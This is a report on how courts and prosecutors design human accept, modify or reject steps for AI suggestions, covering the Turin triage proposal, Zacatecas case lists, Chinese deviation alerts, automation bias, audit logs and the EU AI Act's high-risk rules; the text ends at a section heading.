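# Human approval of AI suggestions in courts and prosecutors' offices: how it is designed and whether it preserves accountability

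## What the AI does, who approves it and what accountability requires

Courts and prosecutors' offices have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work surrounding legal decisions. The software sorts crime reports, checks filings for missing documents, summarises evidence, flags linked cases and drafts passages of rulings. Usually, a judge, prosecutor or clerk must accept, modify or reject each output before it takes effect. Engineers call this design "human in the loop".

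In this report, a suggestion is an AI output meant for the official's own document or decision, such as an offence category or a draft paragraph. An alert is a warning that something may need attention. At the approval step, a named official accepts, modifies or rejects the output, and it enters the official record. An official who departs from a suggestion overrides it.

Adoption is uneven. The Consultative Council of European Prosecutors, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, studied AI in prosecution services using replies from 31 states (CCPE, 2025). Most replies described no use or early development. Where prosecutors did use AI, it mostly helped with simple tasks such as legal research, transcription and translation. A few services were trying it on large bodies of evidence or to predict case outcomes, with a person checking the results. Finland's prosecution service forbids its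 staff to draft official decisions with AI. Portugal is developing a virtual assistant that extracts information from documents, runs searches and helps judges prepare judgments, according to the European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA, 2025). In the United States, KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* quotes the local district attorney's assurance that humans remain in control. Whether that assurance holds depends on what the reviewer actually does, and courts faced a similar problem long before they used AI.

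### Who prepares and who signs

Law clerks and other staff often help prepare the rulings that judges sign. They research the law, write memos and sometimes draft the judgment itself. The fullest European statement on this arrangement is *The Role of Judicial Assistants* (2019), an opinion by the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE). Ireland and the United Kingdom do not let assistants draft judgments, and common law judges may regard writing a judgment as a personal duty. Many other countries let assistants draft, and in a small number they also conduct hearings in minor cases. At supreme courts, assistants often summarise incoming appeals and recommend which ones to admit.

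Under the opinion, the judge supervises the assistant in all of this and remains responsible for every aspect of the decision. This is because the parties have a right to a decision by an impartial tribunal, and the assistant is not part of that tribunal. Assistants may sift through large files, but only the judge may establish and evaluate the facts. Judges must know the law and the facts well enough that decisions "remain fully theirs". On that view, a judge who signs a clerk's draft is responsible for its mistakes and cannot blame the clerk.

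The CCJE's opinion warns that a complete draft, or even a memo that only recommends a result, can steer the judge's thinking, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The risk is greatest when the assistant writes first, without guidance. It persists even when the judge has already formed a preliminary view, because detailed work on a draft is often what changes a first impression, and a judge who hands over the drafting may never do that work. Heavy caseloads make handing it over more tempting. The opinion recommends close supervision but offers no measurements of how well it works, and notes that very few states collect data even on how useful assistants are. Courts inherited from their use of human clerks a rule about who is responsible for the text, but no finding that the judges who sign it catch its errors.

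Some of the old safeguards also depended on the judge's assistant being a person. A judge can ask a clerk why a draft leaves out a witness. Clerks must disclose conflicts of interest, and the CCJE recommends that states consider letting parties challenge a clerk's participation in a case. Software has no such duties, so the people who buy, configure and supervise it have to provide any equivalent.

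In a prosecutor's office, more people share the work. Police officers write the crime report, administrative staff read and register it, and a prosecutor directs the investigation and signs the formal acts. Cerini, Deidda and colleagues report in *Integrating Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems in the Italian Judicial System* that the Turin office receives about 540 crime reports a day, more than 200,000 a year, and that roughly three quarters of them concern unknown suspects. No prosecutor can read 540 reports a day carefully, so a lot of sorting has to happen before a prosecutor opens a file.

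### One crime report, from receipt to signature

The following case in Italy is invented. Italian prosecutors reported no use of AI to the CCPE in 2025, so the points below where AI enters the case are possibilities, several of which the Turin paper proposes. A woman hands in a one-page written complaint at a police station. She writes that her former partner has sent her messages every day for weeks, and that on Sunday he stood outside her flat and shouted that he would hurt her. No officer takes a fuller statement.

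A police officer may use AI to help write the covering report, before anyone in the prosecutor's office has seen the case. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan police departments that use AI this way, and the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. A prosecutor who later reads such a report may not know which sentences AI first drafted.

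The file then reaches the prosecutor's office. Staff open it, identify the people and the alleged offence, assign legal codes, fill in the fields of the case management system and route the file to a prosecutor or a specialised group. Cerini and colleagues describe this as largely manual work. Software could suggest an entry or action at each of these steps, such as names and dates, an offence category or a recipient. It could also raise an alert, for instance if the man's name appears in an earlier file or an annex is missing.

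The next step is registration. Camon explains in *Registrazione della notizia di reato e tempi dell'indagine* that the prosecutor must immediately register any report of a specific and not implausible fact that could fall under a criminal offence. There are separate registers for identified suspects, for unknown suspects and for papers that report no crime. Registering a crime starts the time limit for the investigation. Scholars had worried that a demanding standard for registering a crime would push reports into the no-crime register, where prosecutors could investigate before the time limit began. A 2022 reform therefore set a low threshold and gave judges power to backdate a late entry. The time limit protects the suspect, so software that suggests which register to use affects that protection.

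The prosecutor then investigates with the police. At this stage, AI could transcribe intercepted calls, summarise the messages on the man's phone or draft a request to the judge. At the end, the prosecutor signs either a request to dismiss the case or the document that brings charges. That signature covers a file that an officer, several members of staff and perhaps several programs have shaped, starting at the police station.

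### Administrative tasks, preparatory tasks and legal interpretation

These jobs fall into three classes. Administrative tasks move or format a file without affecting any decision, such as scheduling a hearing or removing names from a ruling before publication. Preparatory tasks organise the material for a decision, as when a clerk or a program summarises evidence, extracts facts, searches for linked cases or proposes an offence category. Legal interpretation applies the law to the facts, for example to decide whether conduct amounts to stalking or whether the evidence is enough to charge. An official who asks AI to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the ruling, with little input of their own, is engaging in substantive delegation.

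Most of the disagreement is about preparatory tasks. Italy's High Council for the Judiciary, in recommendations of October 2025 that Cerini and colleagues summarise, lists document summarisation among the organisational activities that AI may support under supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, a report for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026), argues that much the same activity is high risk when prosecutors can use the summaries to build their theory of a case. It also treats support for legal classification as high risk. The EU's AI Act has its own category of "preparatory task", whose boundaries can be read in more than one way.

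The woman's complaint shows why the stricter placement is more convincing, at least for offence labels. For a list of domestic and gender-based offences, Italian law requires the prosecutor to hear the victim, or whoever reported the facts, within three days of registration. The list in Servizio Studi del Senato's *Poteri del procuratore della Repubblica nei casi di violazione del termine* (2023), a research note for the Italian Senate, includes stalking but not a simple threat. The weeks of messages could support a stalking label, which would trigger this duty. But suppose the software ranks "threat" first because the words shouted on Sunday are the most explicit thing on the page. If a clerk accepts that label, the three-day duty does not arise and the file joins the ordinary queue.

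The duty has limits. Prosecutors may delay the interview to protect minors or the secrecy of the investigation, and Procura di Milano (2021), in guidelines for its own staff, considers that the duty does not apply when the police report already contains the victim's statement. Missing the deadline does not invalidate a later interview. A prosecutor can also correct the label, but a correction in the second week comes too late to meet the three-day deadline, and no one involved thought they were interpreting the law.

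### What accountability and due process require

The CCPE study found that European jurisdictions have no shared understanding of accountability when prosecutors use AI. This report therefore uses a working definition with four conditions, all of which must be met: a named official is responsible for the decision, that official exercised judgment, others can reconstruct how the decision was made, and errors have consequences for those responsible.

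The woman's file shows how naming an official can go wrong. Italian procedure places the duty to register on the prosecutor, but the Turin proposal leaves full responsibility for the final classification with the human operator, who may be an administrative staff member. Unless the office settles in advance who answers for the label, each could reasonably think the other does.

Judgment is much harder to observe, since a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read the file. Pizarro Zúñiga asks for human review that is "substantive, not merely formal", but leaves open how anyone would check this. Reconstruction is easier. It needs an audit trail, a stored record of what the system received, what it suggested and what the human did with the suggestion. Pizarro Zúñiga says this record should include at least the input data, the model version, the output, the human review and the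 final decision.

Consequences can apply to a person or a tool. The bill that the Servizio Studi del Senato analysed would let a chief prosecutor take a case away from a colleague who missed the three-day deadline. A faulty system can be corrected, suspended or withdrawn. An office can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, it may keep perfect logs and name the clerk who approves suggestions, but the clerk may accept them without checking.

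Due process is a separate idea because it protects the parties. Article 111 of the Italian Constitution, in the informal translation on Canestrini Lex's *Italian Criminal Procedure Code* (2000), requires adversarial proceedings, equal conditions for the parties, an impartial judge and a reasonable length of trial. The elements that matter most for AI approval are the right to be heard, an impartial tribunal, a reasoned decision and review by someone else. An AI output can damage any of them. A judge may hear a party after reading a summary that omits that party's argument. A drafting tool may favour the same side in case after case. Reasons that software writes after the decision do not explain why the judge made it, and an appeal court cannot examine an influence that nobody recorded.

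Review is harder still because the defence may see the file late. Suspects in Italy receive a notice when the preliminary investigation ends and may then inspect the file, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *My rights during the investigation*. They have some earlier rights of access, for example when a court restricts their liberty. Otherwise, investigators may follow a label from the first day for months before the defence can question it. Holding someone accountable afterwards would not repair that, and disciplining a clerk for a wrong label would not give the complainant the early interview she missed.

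### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Over-reliance is narrower and means accepting a wrong suggestion in a case the person would have decided correctly without help. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. Offices that use these tools can easily count how often staff accept suggestions, but that figure does not measure quality or carelessness.

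Suppose two clerks in different offices, Anna and Bruno, each handle 1,000 crime reports, and software suggests an offence category for each report. Anna reads every report and her software is right 950 times, while Bruno skims the reports and his software is right 800 times. Suppose also that a clerk who rejects a wrong suggestion enters the correct category, and a clerk who rejects a right suggestion enters a wrong one.

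| | Anna | Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 945 | 790 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 5 | 160 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 45 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong categories in the register | 10 | 170 |

Both clerks accept 95% of suggestions, yet Bruno's register contains seventeen times as many errors. This is possible because the acceptance rate combines three quantities: the share of suggestions that are right (p), the share of right suggestions that the clerk accepts (h), and the share of wrong suggestions that the clerk accepts (m). The rate equals p × h + (1 − p) × m. Anna accepts 10% of wrong suggestions and Bruno accepts 80%. The three values cannot be worked out from the acceptance rate alone, and m matters most for oversight.

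Even Bruno's 160 accepted errors may not all be due to over-reliance. If he would have mislabelled 30 of those reports working from the file alone, over-reliance explains only the other 130. The log can't be used to work this out, because it doesn't record what he would have done without the suggestion. A low acceptance rate is no better as evidence, since a clerk who distrusts the software may be rejecting good suggestions along with bad ones.

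Acceptance rates also leave out half of automation bias, the cases where people overlook something because the software didn't flag it. If the software misses that the man outside the flat appears in an earlier file, there is no alert to accept or reject, so the omission isn't counted. To find out how well its approval step works, an office would have to give a random sample of reports, including files with no alerts, to a second reader who cannot see the software's suggestions.

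## Design papers: how the accept, modify or reject step is built

In an approval step, the screen may show a clerk one offence label or five, before or after the clerk has read the report, and the clerk may have to give a reason. These details, which designers usually settle before anyone uses the system, affect how easily the clerk can notice a mistake.

Cerini and colleagues describe in detail one version of the accept, modify or reject step, for the Turin prosecutor's office. Their paper proposes a design but reports no test of it, and gives no error rates, timings or results from clerks using a prototype. It lists the quality of the training data and the long-term effect on prosecutors among the open questions.

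### The Turin proposal, step by step

Reports reach the office by certified email, from police systems and through digital desks, and many are scans of printed or handwritten pages. Software would first convert these files to a common format and apply optical character recognition, which turns page images into searchable text. It would also analyse the layout, so that later steps can tell a heading from a table or a signature. A mistake at this stage, such as a misread handwritten date, carries into every later step, and a clerk who looks only at the extracted text will not see it.

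Language models then extract the people and institutions involved, the time, place and manner of the alleged conduct, and procedural details such as who sent the report and whether it mentions an earlier case number. If the office has a fixed legal vocabulary, it can restrict the models to recognised categories.

The system would next offer a ranked list of offence categories, each with a confidence score and a short explanation that highlights the supporting passages. For the woman's complaint about her former partner, the list might put "threat" first with a score of 0.6 and highlight Sunday's shouting, then "stalking" with 0.3 and highlight the weeks of messages. A clerk who sees both might notice that stalking fits the whole account better. The highlighting is less useful when the model has missed something, because it only marks text that supports a label already on the list.

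The scores also need to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of labels with a score of 0.6 should be right. Cerini and colleagues don't set a calibration target or a minimum score a label needs before the system offers it.

Once a person has validated this information, the system suggests a prosecutor or unit based on the offence category, the territory, the office's specialised groups and current workloads. If a clerk has accepted a wrong label, the file can therefore go to the wrong group. At the same time, the software compares names, addresses, vehicles, methods and case numbers with existing records and raises an alert when the report may belong with another investigation. Staff and prosecutors can accept, refine or discard these alerts.

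Each step would show its output to a person in an interactive interface. Administrative staff would spend less time typing and more time checking, and would concentrate on ambiguous or complex reports. They would need a way to identify those reports, and if they relied on the confidence score, wrong labels with high scores would get the least attention. With 540 reports a day, a top-ranked label that was right 95% of the time would still be wrong 27 times a day, but spending two minutes on every report would take 18 hours of staff time.

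The system would log the inputs, suggestions and human corrections so that someone could later reconstruct each registration. Engineers would also use the staff's interventions to retrain the models, continuously or at intervals.

The paper's other approval problem concerns wiretaps. Software would split a recording by speaker, estimate the dialect of each segment and send it to a speech-recognition model tuned for that dialect. A language model would then assemble the transcripts and summarise the longer segments, linking each summary to its audio. Reviewers would need those links because speakers switch between dialect and standard Italian and use coded phrases, such as "meeting the accountant" for a clandestine payment. Italian law also forbids transcribing content irrelevant to the investigation, even in draft. Cerini and colleagues accept that automated transcription must follow the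 same rules, but they do not explain how software could do so if it transcribes recordings before their relevance is assessed. They also do not include an accept-or-reject step in this pipeline.

### Weekly lists in Zacatecas

Researchers on a project in the Mexican state of Zacatecas went further by building prediction models and testing them on past cases. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes their work with the state prosecutor's office on the unit that takes in complaints and handles the early stages. The office registers an average of 1,831 new cases a month, formally closes 746 and resolves another 217 through alternative mechanisms. In August 2024, about 55,000 files from earlier years were still open.

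The model estimates how likely each open case is to be "finalised" within six months, and staff receive a weekly list of the 300 highest-ranked cases. A case is finalised when it leaves the unit, either because prosecutors can do nothing more with it or because another unit takes it over. A high rank therefore does not mean that the evidence is strong or the case is urgent.

To test the model, the researchers trained it only on data up to a given date and checked its predictions against what happened next. On average, 73.5% of the listed cases (roughly 220 of 300) were finalised within six months, compared with about 25% (77 of 300) for a random list and for a list ranked by past closure rates. The model can therefore predict which cases will be finalised, but the test doesn't show that listing a case helps to finalise it. The strongest predictor was how often a case had recently passed between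 units, and many such cases might have left the unit anyway.

The researchers plan a randomised trial to settle this. Each week for six weeks, they would take the 600 highest-ranked cases, mark 300 at random for priority review and leave the rest to the normal workflow. Each group would have about 1,800 cases, and they would follow every case for six months.

The same model also lists about 1,000 cases with the lowest chance of being finalised, which officials could review for closure. The best model's list contained, on average, about 319 cases that may have passed the legal time limit for prosecution. An official has to verify each one because the database lacks the exact offence subtype and the events that interrupt the limitation period. It is unclear how much the model improves on random selection, since the paper gives two different figures, 230 and 51, for a random comparison list.

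Prosecutors keep full discretion over whether and how to act on either list, and the software doesn't reassign or close cases. There isn't really an approval step, because a prosecutor overrides the ranking by working on something else. That makes disagreement easy but also invisible, since a prosecutor who considered the list and rejected it looks the same as one who never opened it. The researchers plan to record what officials decide on the stalled cases and how long they take, but a complainant whose case ranks 301st has no decision to challenge.

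### Alerts to the judge and alerts to a superior

Some Chinese courts use alerts that are much harder to ignore. The simplest kind flags missing evidence. Shanghai's 206 System, which the city's High People's Court developed with the company iFlyTek, checks criminal files for each required piece of evidence, according to *China* (2025) from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Zhou (2017) reported in the state newspaper China Daily (*AI takes a look at legal evidence*) that an early version had reviewed 60 cases in a month and correctly identified 48 flaws. The court itself supplied that figure, which is weak evidence of accuracy without the number of false alarms and missed flaws.

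An official can check this kind of alert by opening the file and looking for the missing document. The software helps less when a document is present but false, although one Shanghai police officer claimed in 2019 that it made fabricating evidence impossible.

Alerts about unusual rulings are harder to check. The High People's Court of Jiangsu has a platform that predicts a sentence, calculates how far the actual sentence departs from it and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. If the model predicts 24 months and the judge decides on 15, the alert doesn't show whether the gap comes from a mistake by the judge, a mitigating fact that the model doesn't take into account, or years of earlier sentences that were too harsh.

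The effect of an alert about an unusual judgment depends largely on who receives it. The Diplomat (2019) described two functions that Chinese courts were developing from the same database of judgments. One sends the judge similar cases for reference. The other automatically warns the judge's superiors when a judgment differs significantly from similar cases, and prompts them to start supervising the judge. A judge who gets the alert privately can reread the file, change or keep the ruling, and explain the result to the parties. If a superior gets it, the judge may also have to satisfy someone who did not hear the case and has influence over the judge's career.

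*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) examines official documents on two Chinese court platforms. In Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, the software looks for four types of sensitive case, including those that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. It sends them to a court leader, such as the president or a division chief, who must pick a supervision measure from a list or decline to act. The platform records the choice, the leader's reasons and any failure to respond.

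Under the Yibin rules, a leader cannot rewrite the ruling and must take any disagreement to a meeting of judges or to the court's adjudication committee. But the leader may replace the judge "when necessary". If a judge misses a deadline or breaks another procedural rule, the platform can freeze the case until a leader reviews it.

There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. Before China's judicial reforms, court leaders signed off on other judges' decisions and could influence a case by word of mouth, which left no record and invited corruption. A platform that logs every intervention constrains the leaders too. Treating similar cases alike is also part of fairness, so a court has good reason to look into unexplained differences. But Papagianneas relied on the courts' own descriptions of their model projects and makes no claim about how judges behave when using these systems.

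Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, describes a stricter version, based on fieldwork as well as documents. If a draft judgment triggers a deviation alert, the judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going further. Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. Judges in one Jiangsu court said that their drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice". Luo does not count how many drafts judges change after an alert, and such a count would miss any sentences that judges adjusted in advance to avoid one.

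Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the president of China's Supreme People's Court told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Under this policy, a judge who yields to a superior after an alert is still the only person answerable for the ruling. The court's 2022 guidance also gave users a right to opt out of AI services, though courts cannot enforce it as law.

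### Comparing the design choices

The four designs differ in what they ask of the official and in what happens when the official does nothing.

| | Turin proposal | Zacatecas lists | Yibin platform | Deviation alerts described by Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What appears | Ranked offence categories with scores and passages | 300 cases likely to finish, about 1,000 likely to stall | Alert about a sensitive case | Warning about a draft judgment |
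| Who responds | Clerk or prosecutor | Prosecutor, if they choose | Court leader | Judge, to the court's leadership |
| Reasons required | No rule | None | For taking up or declining the alert | For departing |
| If nobody acts | No rule | Normal workflow continues | Platform records the silence | Judge cannot proceed |
| What the log keeps | Inputs, suggestions and corrections | Case outcomes and, for stalled cases, officials' responses (planned) | Reasons, measures and results | Not described |

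A list of several answers shows the clerk that alternatives exist, which a single label does not, but the right category may still be missing. The clerk therefore needs a way to enter another label without extra effort. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twelve British criminal investigators, one of whom asked for the option to decide manually and for a tool that indicates when its answer is uncertain. These requests were for a system still in development, so they don't show that confidence scores improve decisions. Comparing several answers also takes time, and a clerk with a long queue may just take the top one.

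The order of work may matter more. In the Turin proposal, the clerk sees the suggestions before forming a view. In their research on the 206 System, Wu and Lin (*When Algorithms Meet Justice*, 2026) found that prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts might have justified doing so. They suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. An office as busy as Turin's could hardly do this for every report, but it could hide the ranked list until the clerk has chosen a label for every complaint about a partner or former partner. This would be a workable substitute for selecting offences with short deadlines, such as stalking, because nobody knows in advance which reports involve those offences.

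Wu and Lin also report that judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Better recommendations could explain the difference, but the 206 System also gives its sentencing recommendations to judges, so some of the agreement may come from prosecutors and judges seeing the same recommendation. The judge's approval adds little protection if both start from the same suggestion.

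*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a Shenzhen court where the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it and the judge revises them. This protects the outcome from anchoring, but the reasoning becomes the weak point. The CCJE warned that detailed work on a draft often changes a judge's first impression. A model told to justify a decision will usually do so, and the judge may never discover that the decision was hard to defend. Shenzhen judges also have little time. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that they handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day.

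If a clerk can accept a suggestion with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the rule can push the clerk towards accepting, even if nobody intended that. One investigator whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed was happy to explain changed outputs, but an interview is weak evidence of what people do in a busy office. Requiring written reasons for every acceptance as well would equalise the effort but probably produce stock phrases. It might be better to have the clerk mark the passage that supports the chosen label before the software's highlighting appears, whether or not that label matches the suggestion. Marking a passage takes seconds, and a supervisor can check it.

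The design also needs a rule for suggestions that nobody reviews. If a label suggested by the Turin system takes effect after a day without review, no human has approved it. If the report waits for a review, the office misses its duty to register crimes immediately, and the three-day deadline for hearing a victim of stalking doesn't begin. The safer default is to send the report to a named person for manual registration and to log that the suggestion lapsed. An unopened alert about a linked case could stay visible on the file so that the next prosecutor sees it. Yibin's practice of recording when nobody responds is worth copying here, and it would work without sending anything to a superior.

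### When uncorrected errors become training data

Retraining on staff decisions lets a model adapt to new offences and local drafting habits, but the model can also learn its own mistakes as correct answers if staff accepted them. For example, a model retrained on the register of Bruno, the invented clerk who skims, would learn from the 160 wrong suggestions he accepted.

Engineers who treat that register as the truth will find that the software's suggestions match it in 950 of 1,000 cases, so they will report 95% accuracy when the real figure is 80%. If they then retrain the model on the register, its own errors will be included as correct examples. Anna's office would also report 95% accuracy, but that figure would be correct.

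Errors of this kind tend to cluster. If the model regularly labels complaints like the woman's as threats and clerks correct one in five, four out of five new training examples of such complaints will have the wrong label. The model's confidence in that label may then rise, which gives the next clerk less reason to stop and read.

Cerini and colleagues propose to feed "human interventions" back into the models but don't say whether accepting a suggestion counts as one. Training only on corrections would keep wrongly accepted suggestions out of the training data, but the model would then see mostly unusual reports. The paper also warns that past data may reflect unequal policing and reporting. Nowack and colleagues are more optimistic and expect investigators to spot biased outputs, so that retraining on their feedback reduces the bias. This can only work for biases the investigators notice.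 If they share the model's bias, they will approve the biased outputs, which will then be added to the training data as confirmed.

The other designs can also change the records that later models are trained on. In Zacatecas, if staff turn to the 300 listed cases, the remaining cases may wait longer, and the next model will learn to predict that cases like the remaining ones stall. The planned trial would not measure this, because both of its groups come from the 600 highest-ranked cases. Deviation alerts can have a similar effect. Judges who adjust their sentences to avoid a warning make the record more uniform, and a model trained on that record will treat smaller differences as unusual.

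An office can limit the damage by recording whether each label was a suggestion accepted unchanged, a correction, or an entry made without a suggestion. It should also test the model only on reports that people have labelled without seeing the model's output. The random sample used to check the approval step can also be used for this test. In Turin, a 2% sample would be about 11 reports a day.

### What the log should keep and who should read it

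The audit trail in the Turin proposal covers inputs, suggestions and corrections, but an office would need somewhat more to reconstruct a decision. A model that retrains continuously may rank the same report differently next month, so running it again won't reliably show what the clerk saw. The log has to store the list as the clerk saw it, with its order, scores and highlighted passages, along with the model version. It should also record searches for linked cases that found nothing, since a missing alert otherwise leaves no trace. Timings are useful but easy to misread, because a report can stay open for ten minutes while the clerk does something else.

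A log that only managers can read does little for the parties. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that courts should disclose their use of AI and that the log should let opposing parties and appeal courts examine how the system reached its output. By contrast, Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 System and often don't know that prosecutors are using it.

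Logging can also change the behaviour it records. Papagianneas cites research finding that Chinese court leaders avoided registering their interventions, partly because an entry could trigger an investigation and damage careers. Clerks could react similarly if managers count their overrides, since the easiest way to keep the count low is to accept every suggestion. An office could reduce this risk by giving the full record of a case to the parties and the appeal court but showing managers only office-wide totals.

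### Measuring errors instead of adding procedure

Even a complete log mainly shows that a procedure took place. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that legal institutions have come to rely on procedure because they lack evidence about how well AI tools work. He analysed the rules and guidance on AI in the New York court system. Users are supposed to understand a tool's limits and review its output carefully, but the error rates they would need to do this mostly don't exist. He found training requirements, checklists, approval workflows and unmeasured human review instead.

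Williams wants evidence on how often each tool fails at each task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. For the reviewer, this means measuring the share of correct outputs accepted and the share of incorrect outputs caught, which an acceptance rate doesn't show. Williams proposes shared benchmarks and test software that an office can run on its own confidential files. Each result would list the tool version, document type and jurisdiction. This is a research agenda, and nobody has built the system yet.

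Process records can help establish who did what, but not whether the review would have caught an error. New York's courts keep the prompts that judges and staff enter and treat them as institutional records open to audit and disclosure. Williams cites a New York judge who concluded that draft histories, metadata and prompt logs are the only evidence courts have for now.

Reviewers also cannot reliably catch omissions by reading the output alone. They can look up a citation that seems suspicious, but to discover that a summary left out a witness, they have to go back to the source and redo much of the work.

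Williams's one success story is technology-assisted review, in which software searches a large collection for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade. The set of documents is fixed, people can check a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. Turin's offence labels come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The list of categories is limited, and second readers could label a sample, although they would sometimes disagree about borderline cases such as the woman's complaint. Wiretap summaries and draft reasons are much further from meeting them because they have no single correct version. To learn what the summaries leave out, the office would have to pay people to listen to a sample of full recordings.

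## Legal rules: what the approving official must do

Only some of the rules on AI in courts bind the officials who use it. These include the EU's AI Act, Italy's 2025 AI law, the New York courts' policy for their own staff and a Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment on risk scores. Judges in England and Wales and in the US federal courts work under advisory guidance, and Italy's High Council for the Judiciary has issued recommendations. The binding texts mostly specify who decides and which tools a court may use. Outside New York, explicit instructions to check the AI's output come mainly from the guidance.

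### Which tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that put a system in that class. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that helping with either the research and interpretation or the application is enough, even if the tool never recommends an outcome. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. The guidelines are advisory, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

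On the Commission's reading, software that drafts part of a judgment is high-risk, and the Commission specifically mentions the reasoning. Software that picks precedents by analysing the facts of a case is also high-risk. Keyword search, transcription of hearings, anonymisation and the assignment of cases by workload fall outside point 8(a). A small change in function can change a tool's classification. For example, transcription software could become high-risk if it also summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments.

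Adding an approval step doesn't lower a system's risk class. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and the Commission states that requiring human involvement is not enough to make a system low-risk. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight also exempted them from the class. The human's role matters to classification only as evidence that the software's own task is minor.

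Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some systems that perform minor tasks. A system can qualify if it does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

Narrow procedural tasks include sorting documents into fixed folders, spotting duplicates and flagging incomplete forms. An alert that a crime report lacks an annex would qualify. Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching, linking and supplying general information, such as the relevant legal provisions. A specific recommendation or evaluation of the case goes beyond preparation because, in the Commission's view, it plays a decisive role in the human's decision.

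The exemption for software that flags unusual rulings is narrower than the Act's wording might suggest. A person must complete the assessment before the software compares it with earlier decisions, and the software must not derive criteria from those decisions and propose a new result. Software that predicts a sentence, as Jiangsu's platform does, would probably not qualify. A tool can be exempt if it compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft leaves open, as long as it doesn't suggest answers.

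A system that profiles people can't use any of the exceptions. For other systems, the provider itself assesses whether an exception applies. According to activeMind.legal, the provider must document that assessment before the system goes on the market and must also register the system. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but simplified it. Lawmakers deleted some entries, including a short summary of why the provider considers its system exempt. A defence lawyer who looks up a court tool will therefore see which exception the provider claims, but not the provider's reasons for claiming it.

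### Does an offence label prepare a decision or interpret the law?

The Turin proposal's ranked list of offence categories is a good test of these rules. In the invented complaint about a former partner, the software ranks "threat" above "stalking", and a clerk chooses between them.

Before considering the exceptions, one has to decide what kind of authority a prosecutor is. The Commission generally places prosecutors under point 6 of Annex III, on law enforcement. That point covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim or of offending, lie detectors and similar tools, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, and profiling. Suggesting an offence category is none of these, so if only point 6 applied, the Turin list would carry no high-risk duties.

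Prosecutors may also count as a judicial authority under point 8(a), depending on their independence and on what they use the system for. For guidance, the Commission looks to the Court of Justice's rulings on the European arrest warrant. In 2019 the Court held that German prosecutors could not issue such warrants because the executive might influence their decisions. Italian prosecutors belong to the same independent judiciary as judges, so they have a much stronger claim to count as a judicial authority. The same software could therefore be high-risk in Turin and unregulated in an office that takes instructions from a ministry, even though the complainant needs protection from a wrong label in both places, and arguably more in the second.

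Point 8(a) could cover a prosecutor who registers a complaint, though a provider could still object that the prosecutor isn't judging anything. The Commission describes applying the law to facts as a core activity of adjudication, but it also accepts that prosecutors can sometimes fall under the point. Deciding which offence a set of facts may amount to is one of the prosecutor's tasks closest to a judge's work.

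If point 8(a) applies, the provider has a decent argument for an exception. The Act's explanatory text gives classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. The Commission also exempts a court tool that reads new claims and sorts them into types such as contract or inheritance cases. An offence label looks similar, especially when its immediate use is to send the file to the right group of prosecutors.

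The argument against exempting the Turin software is stronger. Labelling the messages and the shouting as "threat" is a provisional legal judgment, while classifying a claim as an inheritance case has little bearing on who should win. The Commission's claim-sorting tool loses its exemption if it also advises on whether a case is admissible, even when court staff review the advice. Tools that score or rank the material relevant to a decision are also unlikely to count as narrowly procedural, and the Turin software would attach a score and supporting passages to each offence. It would be recommending a legal characterisation of one woman's complaint, which under the draft guidelines is help with interpreting the law. That characterisation can determine whether a prosecutor must hear her within three days.

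The rest of the pipeline might then lose its exemptions too. Text recognition and name extraction are harmless enough alone, but the Commission assesses components together when their joint output materially influences an individual decision, and the Turin modules use one another's output.

The software could avoid the problem by extracting two details, that the complaint concerns a former partner and that the messages went on for weeks, and leaving the offence field empty. The Commission treats extracting similar details, such as the roles of the people in a case, as a narrow procedural task at most. This design would also suit the clerk, who would have a reason to consider stalking without having a suggested answer to accept.

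### What the Act requires of the reviewer

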